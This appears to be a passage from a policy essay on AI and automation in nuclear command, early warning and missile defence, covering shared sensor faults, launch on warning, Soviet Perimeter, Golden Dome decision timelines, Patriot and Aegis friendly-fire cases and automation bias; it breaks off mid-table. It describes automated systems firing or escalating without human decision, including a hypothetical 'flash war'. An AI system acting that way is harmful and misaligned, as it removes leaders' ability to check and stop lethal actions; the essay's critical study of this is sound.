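### When both sensors depend on the same software

The shared component could be a power supply or a clock, but software is especially easy to share. If a program that merges satellite and radar data into one picture mislabels an object, an officer may see two confirmations that both come from one mistake. Sharing can be less visible when engineers write separate programs for the satellite and the radar but train both on the same simulated attacks. Both programs could then misread the same unusual event.

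Better sensors would not solve this. In the invented example, making each sensor's own false alarms ten times rarer without fixing the shared fault would leave the chance that a double alarm was real at about 9%. Adding a third sensor subject to the same fault would not raise it either. An officer should therefore ask how many separate errors would have to occur for all the alarms to be false, not just how many sensors have raised one.

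Testing can't easily show that a shared fault is rare enough. The fault would have to occur less than once in a hundred million hours, or roughly once in 11,000 years, to be no more common than two errors coinciding by chance. Nobody can test a warning system for that long, and simulations leave out events that nobody foresaw, as they do for Golden Dome.

Designers can reduce the danger by keeping the satellite and radar paths separate for as long as possible. Different teams could write the software for each and test it on different data. Duty officers could see each sensor's original report alongside the merged picture. This would slow them down somewhat and would help only if they knew how to read the separate reports.

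### Launch on warning

A false alarm can do more damage if leaders would act on a warning alone. Launching on warning means firing nuclear weapons after sensors report an attack but before any enemy warhead explodes.

Hays describes three options for when the president would retaliate. Under "launch on tactical warning", the president retaliates once the warning system has confirmed a large attack. Under "launch under attack", the president waits for the first nuclear explosions on American or allied territory, though other writers use that phrase for a launch before impact. Under "ride out", the president may wait until the attack is over. American plans contain elements of all three, and Hays says it is not publicly clear which is primary. The government leaves this vague so that no enemy can count on a delay.

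Launch on warning is therefore a documented option for the United States, and keeping missiles ready to fire within minutes makes it possible. That readiness does not require the president to launch, and there is no public evidence that a warning does.

The case for keeping it is that land-based missiles sit in silos whose positions an enemy can find in advance, so a president who waits may lose them. Correll opposed any reduction in the missiles' alert level, telling the senators that they are the most responsive part of the nuclear force. He argued that they deter anything short of a full-scale attack, because an enemy would have to strike so many scattered sites.

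But a president who launches on warning has only sensor reports to go on. In the invented example, even two independent sensors leave a 9% chance that no attack is happening, in which case a launch would start a war. Waiting would provide another kind of evidence, because the United States has detectors, mostly aboard GPS satellites, that register nuclear explosions, though Hays reports that work to modernise them has lagged. Waiting also sacrifices less than it first appears to, because missile submarines hidden at sea could still retaliate after the silos were destroyed.

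The argument depends on how much a country would lose by waiting. A government that trusts its submarines and communications to survive an attack can take time to question a warning, but one that fears an attack would kill its leaders or cut them off from their forces has more reason to fire early, or to arrange for retaliation without relying on those leaders.

### What is known about Perimeter

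The Soviet Union made such an arrangement, called Perimeter. It has a reputation in the West as the "Dead Hand", a machine that would destroy the Soviet Union's enemies after everyone in charge was dead.

The fullest public account of Perimeter comes largely from Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on nuclear command systems. The journalist David Hoffman drew on it in *The Dead Hand* (2009). In that account, Soviet leaders would activate Perimeter during a crisis. If its sensors then registered nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and its links to the high command had failed, the power to retaliate would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch special rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles as they flew across the country. Hoffman writes that Soviet planners also considered a fully automatic version, with no officers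 in the bunker, but decided against it.

Perimeter's existence is well documented. Soviet forces tested a command rocket in 1984, and in 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, told a Russian newspaper that the system was on duty. The rockets alone are not evidence of automation. The United States had its own command rockets from the 1960s, in the Emergency Rocket Communications System, which Cortino and Murphy describe as a missile-launched device for broadcasting launch codes.

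Claims that Perimeter can fire with no person involved, that it is fully armed at all times, or that Russia has handed it to AI remain rumours. The best evidence indicates that the Soviet Union's original system included people. It is not publicly known whether it still does, or what those people are allowed to decide. Karakaev confirmed that Perimeter existed but did not settle either point.

Even on Yarynich's account, the officers in the bunker would have had a limited role. Their leaders would have made the main decision beforehand, by choosing the conditions and switching the system on, much as a ship's captain does by activating a doctrine statement on Aegis. The officers could still refuse, which a machine would not do, but they would have been cut off from their leaders and would have had little evidence on which to base a refusal beyond the readings from the system's own instruments.

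Yarynich argued that Perimeter acted as a restraint, because leaders who knew that retaliation would follow even if they died had less reason to launch on a doubtful warning and could wait to see whether the missiles were real. This is a serious argument, but it depends on the system never treating a communications failure as a sign that the leaders are dead.

### Where AI is entering

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, AI will enter American nuclear systems first through early-warning sensors and decision-support tools. The most concrete public evidence is of work on the sensors. Agahi reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile.

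In the invented example, a filter that spared the duty officers nine out of ten of one sensor's false alarms would also raise the chance that an alarm from that sensor was real from about 0.1% to about 1%. But a program that discards doubtful tracks may also discard the track of a real missile, particularly one unlike those in its training data. Its builders would have to show how many real launches it misses as well as how many false alarms it removes.

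Agahi also suggests using AI to look for odd patterns in sensor readings that point to a malfunction. This would address the cause of several past false alarms. It would help most if the checking program had as little as possible in common with the software it checks.

The Pentagon request that Peck described, for software to combine radar, satellite images and intelligence reports, is harder to judge. Analysts may not be able to read all that data in time without such software, but when every source passes through one program, a single mistake in it can look like several confirmations.

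Air Force officers have also proposed using AI to route messages. In 2025 Major General Ty Neuman, who oversees planning at the command that runs the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, told a conference that AI should find the fastest and most secure path for an order from the president to the forces. An enemy might have compromised some of the many possible routes, and he said a human operator would not be able to tell which, according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). If the people who receive an order still verify it independently, a routing error could delay or lose a genuine order but could not create a false one, so it would threaten "always" much more than "never". That protection would disappear if the same software also decided whether a message was authentic.

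General Anthony Cotton, who then led Strategic Command, said in 2024 that it was developing AI decision-support tools. If a president asked how to carry out an idea, Cotton wanted to be able to offer options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. He also wanted AI to help process intelligence and track the condition of his forces. He said the command did not have, and would never have, an equivalent of the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the film *WarGames*.

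Cotton's successor, Correll, similarly says that AI will help with key decisions without replacing the people who make them, and that it can flag signs of change long before an analyst would notice them (GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*). He admits that the United States is "not where we need to be yet" in putting new technology to use. The commanders consistently say in public that they want AI to sort data, move messages and draft options quickly, and the president to decide.

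Their assurance applies more to the decision than to the information behind it. Neuman argued that people must stay in the loop because AI is only as good as its data, and that if the data were corrupt, no one could tell whether the output was sound. That is a good reason not to let AI decide, but the person in the loop would have the same problem unless they could check the output against something that had not passed through the same software. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) reports that its scientific advisers similarly feared that keeping a human in the loop may be necessary but not sufficient.

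AI might also give people more time to think. Hays suggests that if AI clarified the warning data sooner, more decision-makers could join the conference calls and talk for longer. That would depend on leaders using the extra time to deliberate.

In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp judged that bringing AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They said some work continued, such as on the cybersecurity of NC3, but for now the department was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. It had used AI for intelligence and planning in the war with Iran.

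That is reassuring about the launch chain, but less so about the information that reaches it. Cortino and Murphy list intelligence among the sources that NC3 uses to monitor foreign forces. An AI summary reporting that an adversary was dispersing its missiles could therefore reach the people who assess a nuclear warning, even if the AI system wasn't built for nuclear use. If the summary were wrong, it could make them more likely to believe the next alarm.

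## Why faster response leaves less time for human review

The missile's flight time limits how long people have to check a warning they doubt. A long-range missile from Russia could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, according to the Congressional Research Service, and one from a submarine near the American coast in about half that. Short-range missiles arrive much sooner. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004) gives flight times of 6 to 7 minutes for Iraq's Al Hussein, a modified Scud, and 3 to 4 minutes for the smaller Al Samoud.

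### Where the minutes go

Most of a nuclear missile's flight passes before the president can consider the attack or after the deadline for deciding how to respond. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, Blair (2019), a former missile launch officer, estimated how the United States could launch its land-based missiles before a Russian attack destroyed them.

| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
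|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the missile's heat |
| 4 | Warning officers report how confident they are that it threatens North America |
| 4–9 | Staff notify the president and connect advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles, and officers confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president gives an order, and the Pentagon sends it |
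| 20–22 | Crews check the order and prepare their missiles |
| 22–27 | American missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

The president gets about seven of the 30 minutes. The radars may not confirm the attack until minute 15, which might leave the president only two minutes to think with evidence from both kinds of sensor.

If a missile arrived in 15 minutes, this schedule would leave no time to deliberate. Ten minutes would pass before the first briefing ended, and the order would need another five to reach the crews and take effect.

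NTI gives a longer figure of 18 to 28 minutes, but that is a maximum for warning and decision together. NTI subtracts only the time for launch procedures, which is about 2 minutes for land-based missiles and 12 for submarine missiles.

The deadline at minute 17 applies only to missiles in silos. In Blair's schedule, American submarines start firing only after the Russian warheads have landed. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study required by Congress, stresses that the president may always take longer. It adds that officers recognised every past false missile warning before it reached the point of a presidential decision. The Heritage Foundation's *Our ICBMs Are Not On “Hair Trigger” Alert* likewise denies that the president must either use the land-based missiles or lose them. Both are right that the president need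 not decide within the seven minutes, but a president who feared losing the silos, or being killed, would still feel pressure to do so.

Air and missile defence crews cannot wait in the same way, because an interceptor launched too late is useless. Bertuccelli divides a Patriot engagement into 20 seconds for detection, 10 to 60 seconds for the crew to verify the target, and 20 seconds to choose a launcher and load data into the interceptor. If the incoming missile flies for three minutes, that leaves 80 to 130 seconds for everything else, including the interceptor's flight. The crew's check is the only step whose length varies widely, so it is the obvious one to shorten when time is short.

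Warships can have even less time. Commander Justin Smith, who captained the American destroyer USS Mason during the Houthi attacks in the Red Sea, said he could see a ballistic missile one to two minutes before it arrived and had 9 to 15 seconds to decide what to do (Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*). His ship and three others had shot down more than a dozen such missiles. A trained crew that expects an attack can evidently make this decision in seconds, at least when few missiles arrive together.

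### What a minute of review costs in orbit

Golden Dome's orbital interceptors would have to intercept a long-range missile during its boost phase, while its engines are burning. Lamb (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal*, gives 2 to 5 minutes for this phase, followed by 20 to 30 minutes of coasting through space and less than a minute of descent.

In *The "Golden Dome"*, a talk to the American Physical Society, Lamb (2026) put the boost phase of a typical solid-fuel missile at about 170 seconds. Even an automatic system probably could not fire until 45 seconds after ignition, and it would usually need at least another 30 seconds to establish that the rocket was a long-range missile on an attack path. Lamb calculates that with only those 30 seconds for assessment, the United States would need 4,000 interceptors in orbit to stop one missile and 40,000 to stop ten launched together. Allowing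 more time to decide would require many more interceptors.

The reason is that an interceptor can reach only as far as it can fly before the missile's engines stop. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, use a simple model:

reach = (missile's burn time − time before the interceptor is released) × interceptor's speed

Russia's Topol missile burns for about 186 seconds. An interceptor that travels at 4 kilometres per second and launches 45 seconds after the missile can reach 564 kilometres before the missile burns out. If an officer spent another minute reviewing the target, it could reach only 324 kilometres. The area an interceptor covers is proportional to the square of that distance, so the defence would need about three times as many interceptors to cover a single launch site. The increase would be smaller if the enemy's launchers were spread out, but longer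 review would still require more interceptors.

Releasing the interceptor after 15 seconds instead of 45 would, by the same calculation, reduce the number needed by about a third, which gives designers a reason to remove people from the decision. Stein and colleagues say this faster release would require a technical breakthrough and highly automated command and control. It would leave "functionally no decision time", and the system might attack a peaceful space launch or a research rocket. Yet they infer that the Congressional Budget Office assumed a delay of about 15 seconds in a recent estimate.

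An attacker could also make the window shorter. The physicist Richard Garwin suggested in 1990 that an adversary could build missiles that burn for only 100 seconds. An officer who began a one-minute review 45 seconds into the burn would finish five seconds after the engines had stopped.

### One minute and twenty targets

The number of targets can matter as much as their speed. Suppose a missile will reach a city in 180 seconds. The defenders need 60 seconds to detect and track it, and their interceptor takes another 60 seconds to reach it, which leaves 60 seconds for human review.

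With one missile, an officer can spend the whole minute checking the track, comparing it with another sensor and asking a colleague. If twenty missiles arrive together and the officer must approve each shot, the calculation is:

(180 − 60 − 60) ÷ 20 = 3 seconds per target

Three seconds is barely enough to read the computer's label, let alone question it.

Faster software helps little. If it cut tracking time in half, the officer would have 90 seconds to review twenty targets, or 4.5 seconds each. Spending a full minute on each would take one officer 20 minutes, nearly seven times as long as the missile's flight.

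Adding officers would help more. Twelve people sharing the work would have 36 seconds per target, though they would have to coordinate to avoid assigning the same interceptor twice. But the industry often presents AI as a way to use fewer people. Wald, who wants people on the loop, told Defense One that AI could reduce the number needed for fire control from a dozen to two. If a commander wanted those two to approve every target, they would have six seconds for each.

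The officer could instead approve all twenty targets as a group. A minute might be enough to confirm that they came from a hostile area and were following ballistic paths, but the officer would learn little about any one of them. If each track had an independent 1% chance of being a friendly aircraft that the computer had mislabelled, the group would have about an 18% chance of containing at least one. Software could help by picking out the two most doubtful tracks, so that the officer could examine each for 30 seconds and approve the other 18 together. That is probably the best use of the minute, but it depends on the software correctly identifying which of its labels are doubtful.

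The other choice is to approve a rule before the attack, as Aegis crews do. The operator then has a minute to stop the system instead of a minute to authorise it. But a person watching twenty engagements in that time still has only three seconds for each, so it is no easier to veto well than to approve well.

In a real attack, missiles may arrive a few at a time, so the officer can start reviewing the first while the radar is still tracking the last. That gives a capable crew more time than the example does. A determined attacker would try to remove that extra time by launching all the missiles at once.

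### When each side automates because the other has

If one country's forces can decide faster, its rivals have a reason to automate too. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre calls this a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make others less safe, and they respond. Robert Work, then the deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines could make decisions faster, "even if they're bad". A state might prefer to keep people in charge and still conclude that being slower is too dangerous.

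Scharre returned to the problem in *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), written for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Swarms of drones could present more threats than people can handle, so defenders would rely more on autonomous systems. As people handed more tasks to machines, they would no longer be able to supervise everything the machines did and would have to trust them.

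Two automated systems might also react to each other before anyone understands what is happening, a danger sometimes called a flash war. Suppose one country's software detects unusual radar activity across a border and automatically disperses its mobile missile launchers. The other country's software classifies the dispersal as preparation for an attack and puts its own forces on alert. The first system detects the alert and responds again. Within minutes, both countries are ready for war without a decision from any leader, even though each program may be following its rules correctly.

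Fast weapons clearly push defenders to automate, but there is much less evidence that one side automates because the other has. In 1991, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraq's Scuds, which were fast but not automated. Scharre describes a competition to automate as "possible to envision". He also argued in 2021 that there was no AI arms race in the usual sense, partly because AI research accounted for only about 0.7% of the Pentagon's 2020 budget. That figure is now old, and a competition in speed need not cost much, but it is still a reason to be cautious about the more dramatic claims.

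Scharre relies on an analogy with financial markets to argue that two automated systems could escalate against each other. Trading programs buy and sell in milliseconds and have contributed to "flash crashes", in which prices move suddenly and sharply. In May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. Such crashes are evidence that competing automated systems can together produce a result that none of their owners wanted.

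The 2010 crash is weaker evidence about war. Traders' programs act on the same prices, and each trade immediately changes what the others see. Military forces move more slowly and often cannot see each other clearly. An interceptor that destroys an incoming missile does not automatically cause the other side to fire again, and in the United States a nuclear launch still requires the president. The analogy therefore fits automatic alerts, cyber operations and drone swarms better than nuclear war. However, nobody can undo a missile strike the way stock exchanges cancelled some of the trades made during the crash.

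Market regulators also require "circuit breakers", which halt trading for all traders for a set time when prices move too fast, but no authority can impose a similar pause on rival states. A government could build a pause into its own system, for example by requiring a person to approve any change in alert level, but it might worry that its opponent would exploit the delay.

### The dispute over decision time

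Lisa Porter wants Golden Dome's command and control to be fully autonomous and thinks the argument about human approval is already over. At an August 2025 discussion, published as Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Virtual CRT Space Based Interceptors* (2025), she ruled out having a person on the loop as well as in it. She said planners could assume 20 minutes for each missile when the threat was a few missiles from a rogue state, but a major power would launch many at once, with decoys, while jamming the links between sensors and weapons. No command centre would have a complete picture, so the parts of the system would have to operate without central direction.

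She gave the example of an interceptor chasing a hypersonic missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre. The interceptor would have less than about seven seconds between its last update from outside and the moment when its own sensor had to find the target. This proves less than she suggests, because the seven seconds begin after the interceptor has been launched. The example shows that the interceptor must steer itself, as guided missiles have long done, but not that software must decide to launch it.

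Porter's argument about the number of tracks is stronger, because nobody can examine hundreds of them one by one. But she also expects the sensors to receive noisy data and, probably, false signals from the enemy. An autonomous system would act on that data too. People might still notice that the attack as a whole made no sense, for instance because it appeared to come from a country with no reason to start a war.

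In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, judges that the risks to stability from greatly accelerating nuclear decisions, or from reducing people's part in them, probably outweigh the benefits. In a real crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence that leaders are using. He also fears AI that could reliably find submarines and mobile launchers. A country that no longer trusted its submarines to survive would have more reason to strike early, so an adversary's AI could take away far more time than the country's own AI had saved.

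Porter and Shanahan mostly discuss different weapons, and one could accept both arguments, since a missile defence that fires automatically need not rush the president's decision. But the two timetables are hard to separate when the interceptors are in orbit. A solid-fuel missile's engines stop after about three minutes, while in Blair's schedule the warning officers first report their confidence at minute four. To hit the missile while its engines are burning, Golden Dome would have to fire its orbital interceptors before the president had heard of the attack. If the alarm were false, the president's first briefing might have to cover interceptors the United States had already fired.

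Others expect technology to give leaders more time. Chambers and colleagues, like Hays, see faster identification of a threat as a way to give leaders longer to deliberate, and they also recommend better tools for showing a president what is happening. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* says missile defence itself can give senior decision-makers time and options in a crisis. A president who trusted missile defences to stop a small attack would have less reason to retaliate at once.

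In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation (2026) proposes improving decisions by having AI estimate how an adversary would respond to each American option, while people decide. In his hypothetical example, a model gives a 10% chance that China would answer a conventional strike on one of its naval bases with a nuclear attack on Guam. Planners could use such estimates to think through their options before a crisis reached its final minutes. However, there have been no comparable wars against which to check the 10% figure, and a precise number may look better founded than it is.

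### Who gets the time that AI saves

Whether AI gives leaders more time depends on which step it shortens and how the military uses the time saved. On Blair's schedule, if AI let every step before the president's deliberation finish two minutes sooner, the president would have nine minutes instead of seven. But both extra minutes would come before the radars had confirmed anything, because better software cannot make a radar detect a missile that is still below its horizon.

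Saving two minutes in sending and checking the order would be more valuable, because the president could wait until minute 19, with more radar evidence, and the missiles could still leave on time. This would be a gain only if the checks remained as strict and the president used the later deadline, since the time saved would also allow an earlier launch.

Recognising an attack before it starts could save much more time. Chambers and colleagues recommend better warning of an adversary's preparations, so that officials can start developing options before a launch. In a small-scale example from the Red Sea, Rear Admiral Mark Miguez said that his ships would detect a Houthi surveillance drone and then, five or ten minutes later, a missile attack. A crew that recognised the pattern had minutes to prepare before an attack that would leave only seconds to decide. But an early sign is less certain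 than a launch, and if commanders respond to it by striking first, the extra warning will have made the fighting start sooner.

Military organisations have good reasons to use any time they save to act sooner. An interceptor that leaves earlier can meet its target farther away and may allow a second shot if the first misses. For interceptors based in orbit, earlier release also means that a smaller and cheaper constellation is enough. General Cotton told the Senate in 2025 that Strategic Command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making", which could mean more time to think or simply an earlier decision.

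Commanders who want people to have the time saved by faster detection would need to reserve it for review. They could set a minimum review period when there are few targets and state when the system may skip it. They could then use exercises to measure how long people have between receiving a usable picture and having to decide, before and after the military installs the software. If AI makes detection 30 seconds faster but that interval stays the same, people have gained no time for review.

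## What happens to human judgment when people supervise automation

Extra review time helps only if the reviewer can recognise a mistake, and that gets harder when people supervise a machine that is nearly always right. The best public evidence comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Hawley, the Army psychologist, later led the Army's efforts to understand why the crews missed the system's errors.

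### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its computer labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew sent a radio query, received no reply and fired, killing both airmen.

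The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors. One was the computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile, which was broad enough to cover many types of missile from around the world. The Tornado met this definition when it started its descent. The investigators thought the definition should have been much narrower and matched to the threat from Iraq.

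The aircraft's identification equipment had also failed, probably because it lost power, and nothing in the cockpit warned the aircrew. The battery could send only one of the two kinds of query that might have identified the jet, since it did not have the codes for the other. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters through a radio link with a neighbouring battery. As a result, the battery's crew had poor information about what else was flying.

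The investigators concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. The Ministry says the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may refer to different parts of the engagement.

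The crew decided to fire and killed two allies. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the American inquiry found that they had followed their procedures and rules of engagement.

### The second look that failed

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders put the launchers on standby, apparently to allow a second look at each target, but left the batteries in automatic mode.

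Electromagnetic interference then created a false track, which a Patriot radar reported as a ballistic missile. At battalion headquarters, the tactical director, the officer in charge of the engagement, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director only meant to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the supposed target, it switched on its own seeker. The seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot died.

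The new safeguard had turned an order to prepare into the last human decision before firing. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. Commanders could have avoided this problem by also switching the batteries to semi-automatic mode, but Hawley considers that mode too slow for ballistic missiles.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director, who could have aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair. He believed the board was judging with hindsight, and he doubted that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18.

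In a third incident, an American aircraft, identified in news reports as an F-16, fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site. Like the other two, this incident happened partly because American and allied forces could not reliably identify one another, though it was not a failure to supervise Patriot. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises.

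### What two errors in eleven can show

American Patriot units engaged 11 targets in the invasion: nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft. Fratricides, or mistaken attacks on one's own or allied forces, therefore made up 18% of engagements. The Army considered this rate unacceptable, but 11 engagements are too few to estimate it precisely. If every engagement carried the same independent risk of error, the 95% confidence interval for that risk would run from about 2% to 52%.

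The percentage also depends on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles instead of nine and the crews had made the same two mistakes, the rate would have been about 2%, but the same three people would have died.

The Defense Science Board compared the nine missile engagements with about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. With some 60 batteries deployed, Patriots may have had millions of chances to mislabel a friendly aircraft. Even a tiny chance of error each time would make a friendly-fire shootdown likely. Nuclear early warning has the same problem, because its systems also have many chances to mistake something harmless for an attack.

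The board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. It counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. It thought the system's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor fit for airspace full of friendly aircraft.

### How crews learned to trust the system

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The Army had taught Patriot crews to do this. Tests had already shown that the computer sometimes misclassified tracks, but the crews' training and procedures did not cover the problem. Patriot had seemed to do well against Iraq's Scuds in 1991, despite a clock error that let one through, and Hawley describes the culture that followed as "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

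Over the same period, the Army reduced its crews' training and experience, and often put inexperienced people in key positions. Its inquiry criticised the training for rewarding "rote drills" over judgement. A crew could pass by performing each routine correctly without facing a case in which the computer was wrong.

Hawley had warned the Army about these dangers in an unpublished paper in 1992. After the shootdowns, an officer on the investigating team told him that he had predicted in it everything that happened. The officer already knew the outcome, so this judgment is weaker evidence than a forecast with a date and a number. But the paper shows that the Army could have known about the problem 11 years earlier.

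### From acting to monitoring

Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, explain why supervising a machine is harder than it looks. Someone who runs an air defence by hand keeps track of the situation by doing the work. When a computer takes over, that person does only what the designers could not automate and must monitor the rest. Together, these tasks may not make a sensible job.

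Hawley and colleagues cite research showing that even highly motivated people struggle to keep their attention on a quiet display for more than about half an hour. As their attention lapses, operators lose track of what the system is doing and why, so they take longer to notice a fault and to step in. Over months or years, they also lose skills they no longer practise.

The computer handles routine cases well, so the operator mostly has to intervene when something unusual happens. The operator then has to work out what is happening, decide whether the machine is wrong and take over, perhaps within seconds. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's investigation, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

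Greater reliability can make operators worse at catching a computer's mistakes. Suppose one computer mislabels one track in 20 and another mislabels one in 10,000. Operators of the first will learn to check it, but operators of the second may finish a posting without seeing an error and have no reason to expect one. The second computer is still far better overall, but its operators are more likely to miss the rare mistakes it makes.

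Simulators can provide only some of the missing experience. Crews may also get worse at working together. If the computer does most of the coordinating, crew members talk to each other less and may be out of practice when they suddenly need to coordinate themselves.

This account fits the F/A-18 shootdown well, since the tactical director had lost track of which mode the batteries were in. It fits the Tornado shootdown less well. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado do not seem to have been inattentive, since they noticed the track, queried it and fired in time. They lacked other information and had little reason to doubt the label, so misplaced trust explains their mistake better than boredom does. Hawley supports his claim about declining skill with research in aviation and other fields, and with the Army's staffing practices. He does not report measurements of the same Patriot crews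 before and after they began to rely on automation.

Before an operational test in 2006, the Army changed the software and added a new coordination centre to give crews a better view of the situation. Hawley reports that simulated fratricides, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too frequent in the test. The test crews had been poorly prepared, so the result does not show whether better training would have solved the problem.

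Hawley thinks that defending against a large missile attack requires automation, and that a crew who trust the computer too little could interfere when it is most important to let it act alone. He writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, and he advises teaching crews when the system is likely to be wrong, giving them hard cases to practise on, and keeping them in the job long enough to become experts. But he has come to doubt that anyone can supervise such a system reliably.

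### A navy that trusted its people

The Navy's Aegis system can do much the same things as the Army's Patriot, but Kahn and colleagues found that the two services used them very differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode.

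Navy training also encouraged doubt. A 1991 manual warned that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might be faulty, and told crews to send as many aircraft as possible to check a contact that did not reply. That advice might have saved the Tornado. But if time was short and no correct reply came, crews had to assume the contact was an enemy, so the Navy's more sceptical approach then led to the same decision as the Army's.

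The strongest evidence against simply trusting people more is the case of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing nearly 300 people. The ship, one of the first with Aegis, was fighting Iranian vessels in the Persian Gulf. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. Aegis had tracked the airliner correctly and, according to Kahn and colleagues, identified it as civilian, but the crew took it for a military aircraft.

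Unlike the Patriot crews, who had accepted a false label, the crew of the Vincennes had correct data but misread it because they expected an attack. The passengers would probably have lived if the crew had relied more on the computer.

A more recent and less clear-cut case came in December 2024, when another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, shot down an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier it was protecting in the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. The downed jet's crew survived. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing drones and cruise missiles at the ships. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), the jets appeared on the Gettysburg's screens as "unknown", and the cruiser's crew took them for cruise missiles.

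The U.S. Navy blamed poor cohesion, a lack of joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning people did not challenge one another strongly enough. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that some people called for a ceasefire but others ignored or did not hear them. Equipment also failed, and the Navy later spent $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. Having several people involved did not help when the system gave them poor information and they did not correct each other.

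These cases cannot show whether the Army's or the Navy's approach is safer, because the two services face different threats and nobody has published how often their crews prevented mistakes. A shootdown leads to an investigation, but an operator who rejects a false track may leave no public record.

### When a person makes a system safer

The cases undermine the claim that a system is safe because a person is in the loop. How much the person helps depends partly on what they are allowed to do.

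Suppose a computer examines a million friendly aircraft and wrongly labels 1,000 of them as hostile. A reviewer catches half of these errors. If the reviewer can only veto shots that the computer recommends, the number of friendly aircraft in danger falls from 1,000 to 500.

If the reviewer can also declare an aircraft hostile when the computer has labelled it friendly, and does so wrongly once in every 1,000 cases, that adds 999 errors to the 500 that remain, for a total of 1,499. The system is then more dangerous to friendly aircraft than with no reviewer, even though the reviewer catches half of the computer's mistakes and is right about 99.9% of the aircraft the computer labelled correctly.

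The numbers are invented, but they help explain how people could fail in opposite ways in 1988 and 2003. The crew of the Vincennes could fire on an aircraft that the computer had tracked correctly. A Patriot operator who approves or rejects the computer's recommendations cannot make that mistake, but may fail to notice when the computer is wrong.

People limited to a veto could not fire at a real threat that the computer had missed, and they might also veto a shot at a real missile. A compromise would be to let a person fire against the computer's label only if a second person agreed or another sensor supported the decision.

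The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have refused to fire, but almost everything they knew about the aircraft came from the system that had mislabelled it. A voice link to someone who knew which aircraft were returning might have helped more than another person looking at the same screen.

### What an experiment on 9,000 people found

Experiments, unlike accidents, can vary one thing at a time. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Kahn also led the comparison of Patriot and Aegis.

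Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly or fully obscured image. They gave an answer and, in most rounds, then received advice, which was sometimes wrong. The advice supposedly came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either extensively trained and tested or still in training. Participants could then change their answer.

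They switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. How often they switched after advice from AI depended on how much they already knew about AI, as these estimates show with other factors held constant.

| Background in AI | Switching at the lowest level | Highest switching rate | Switching at the highest level |
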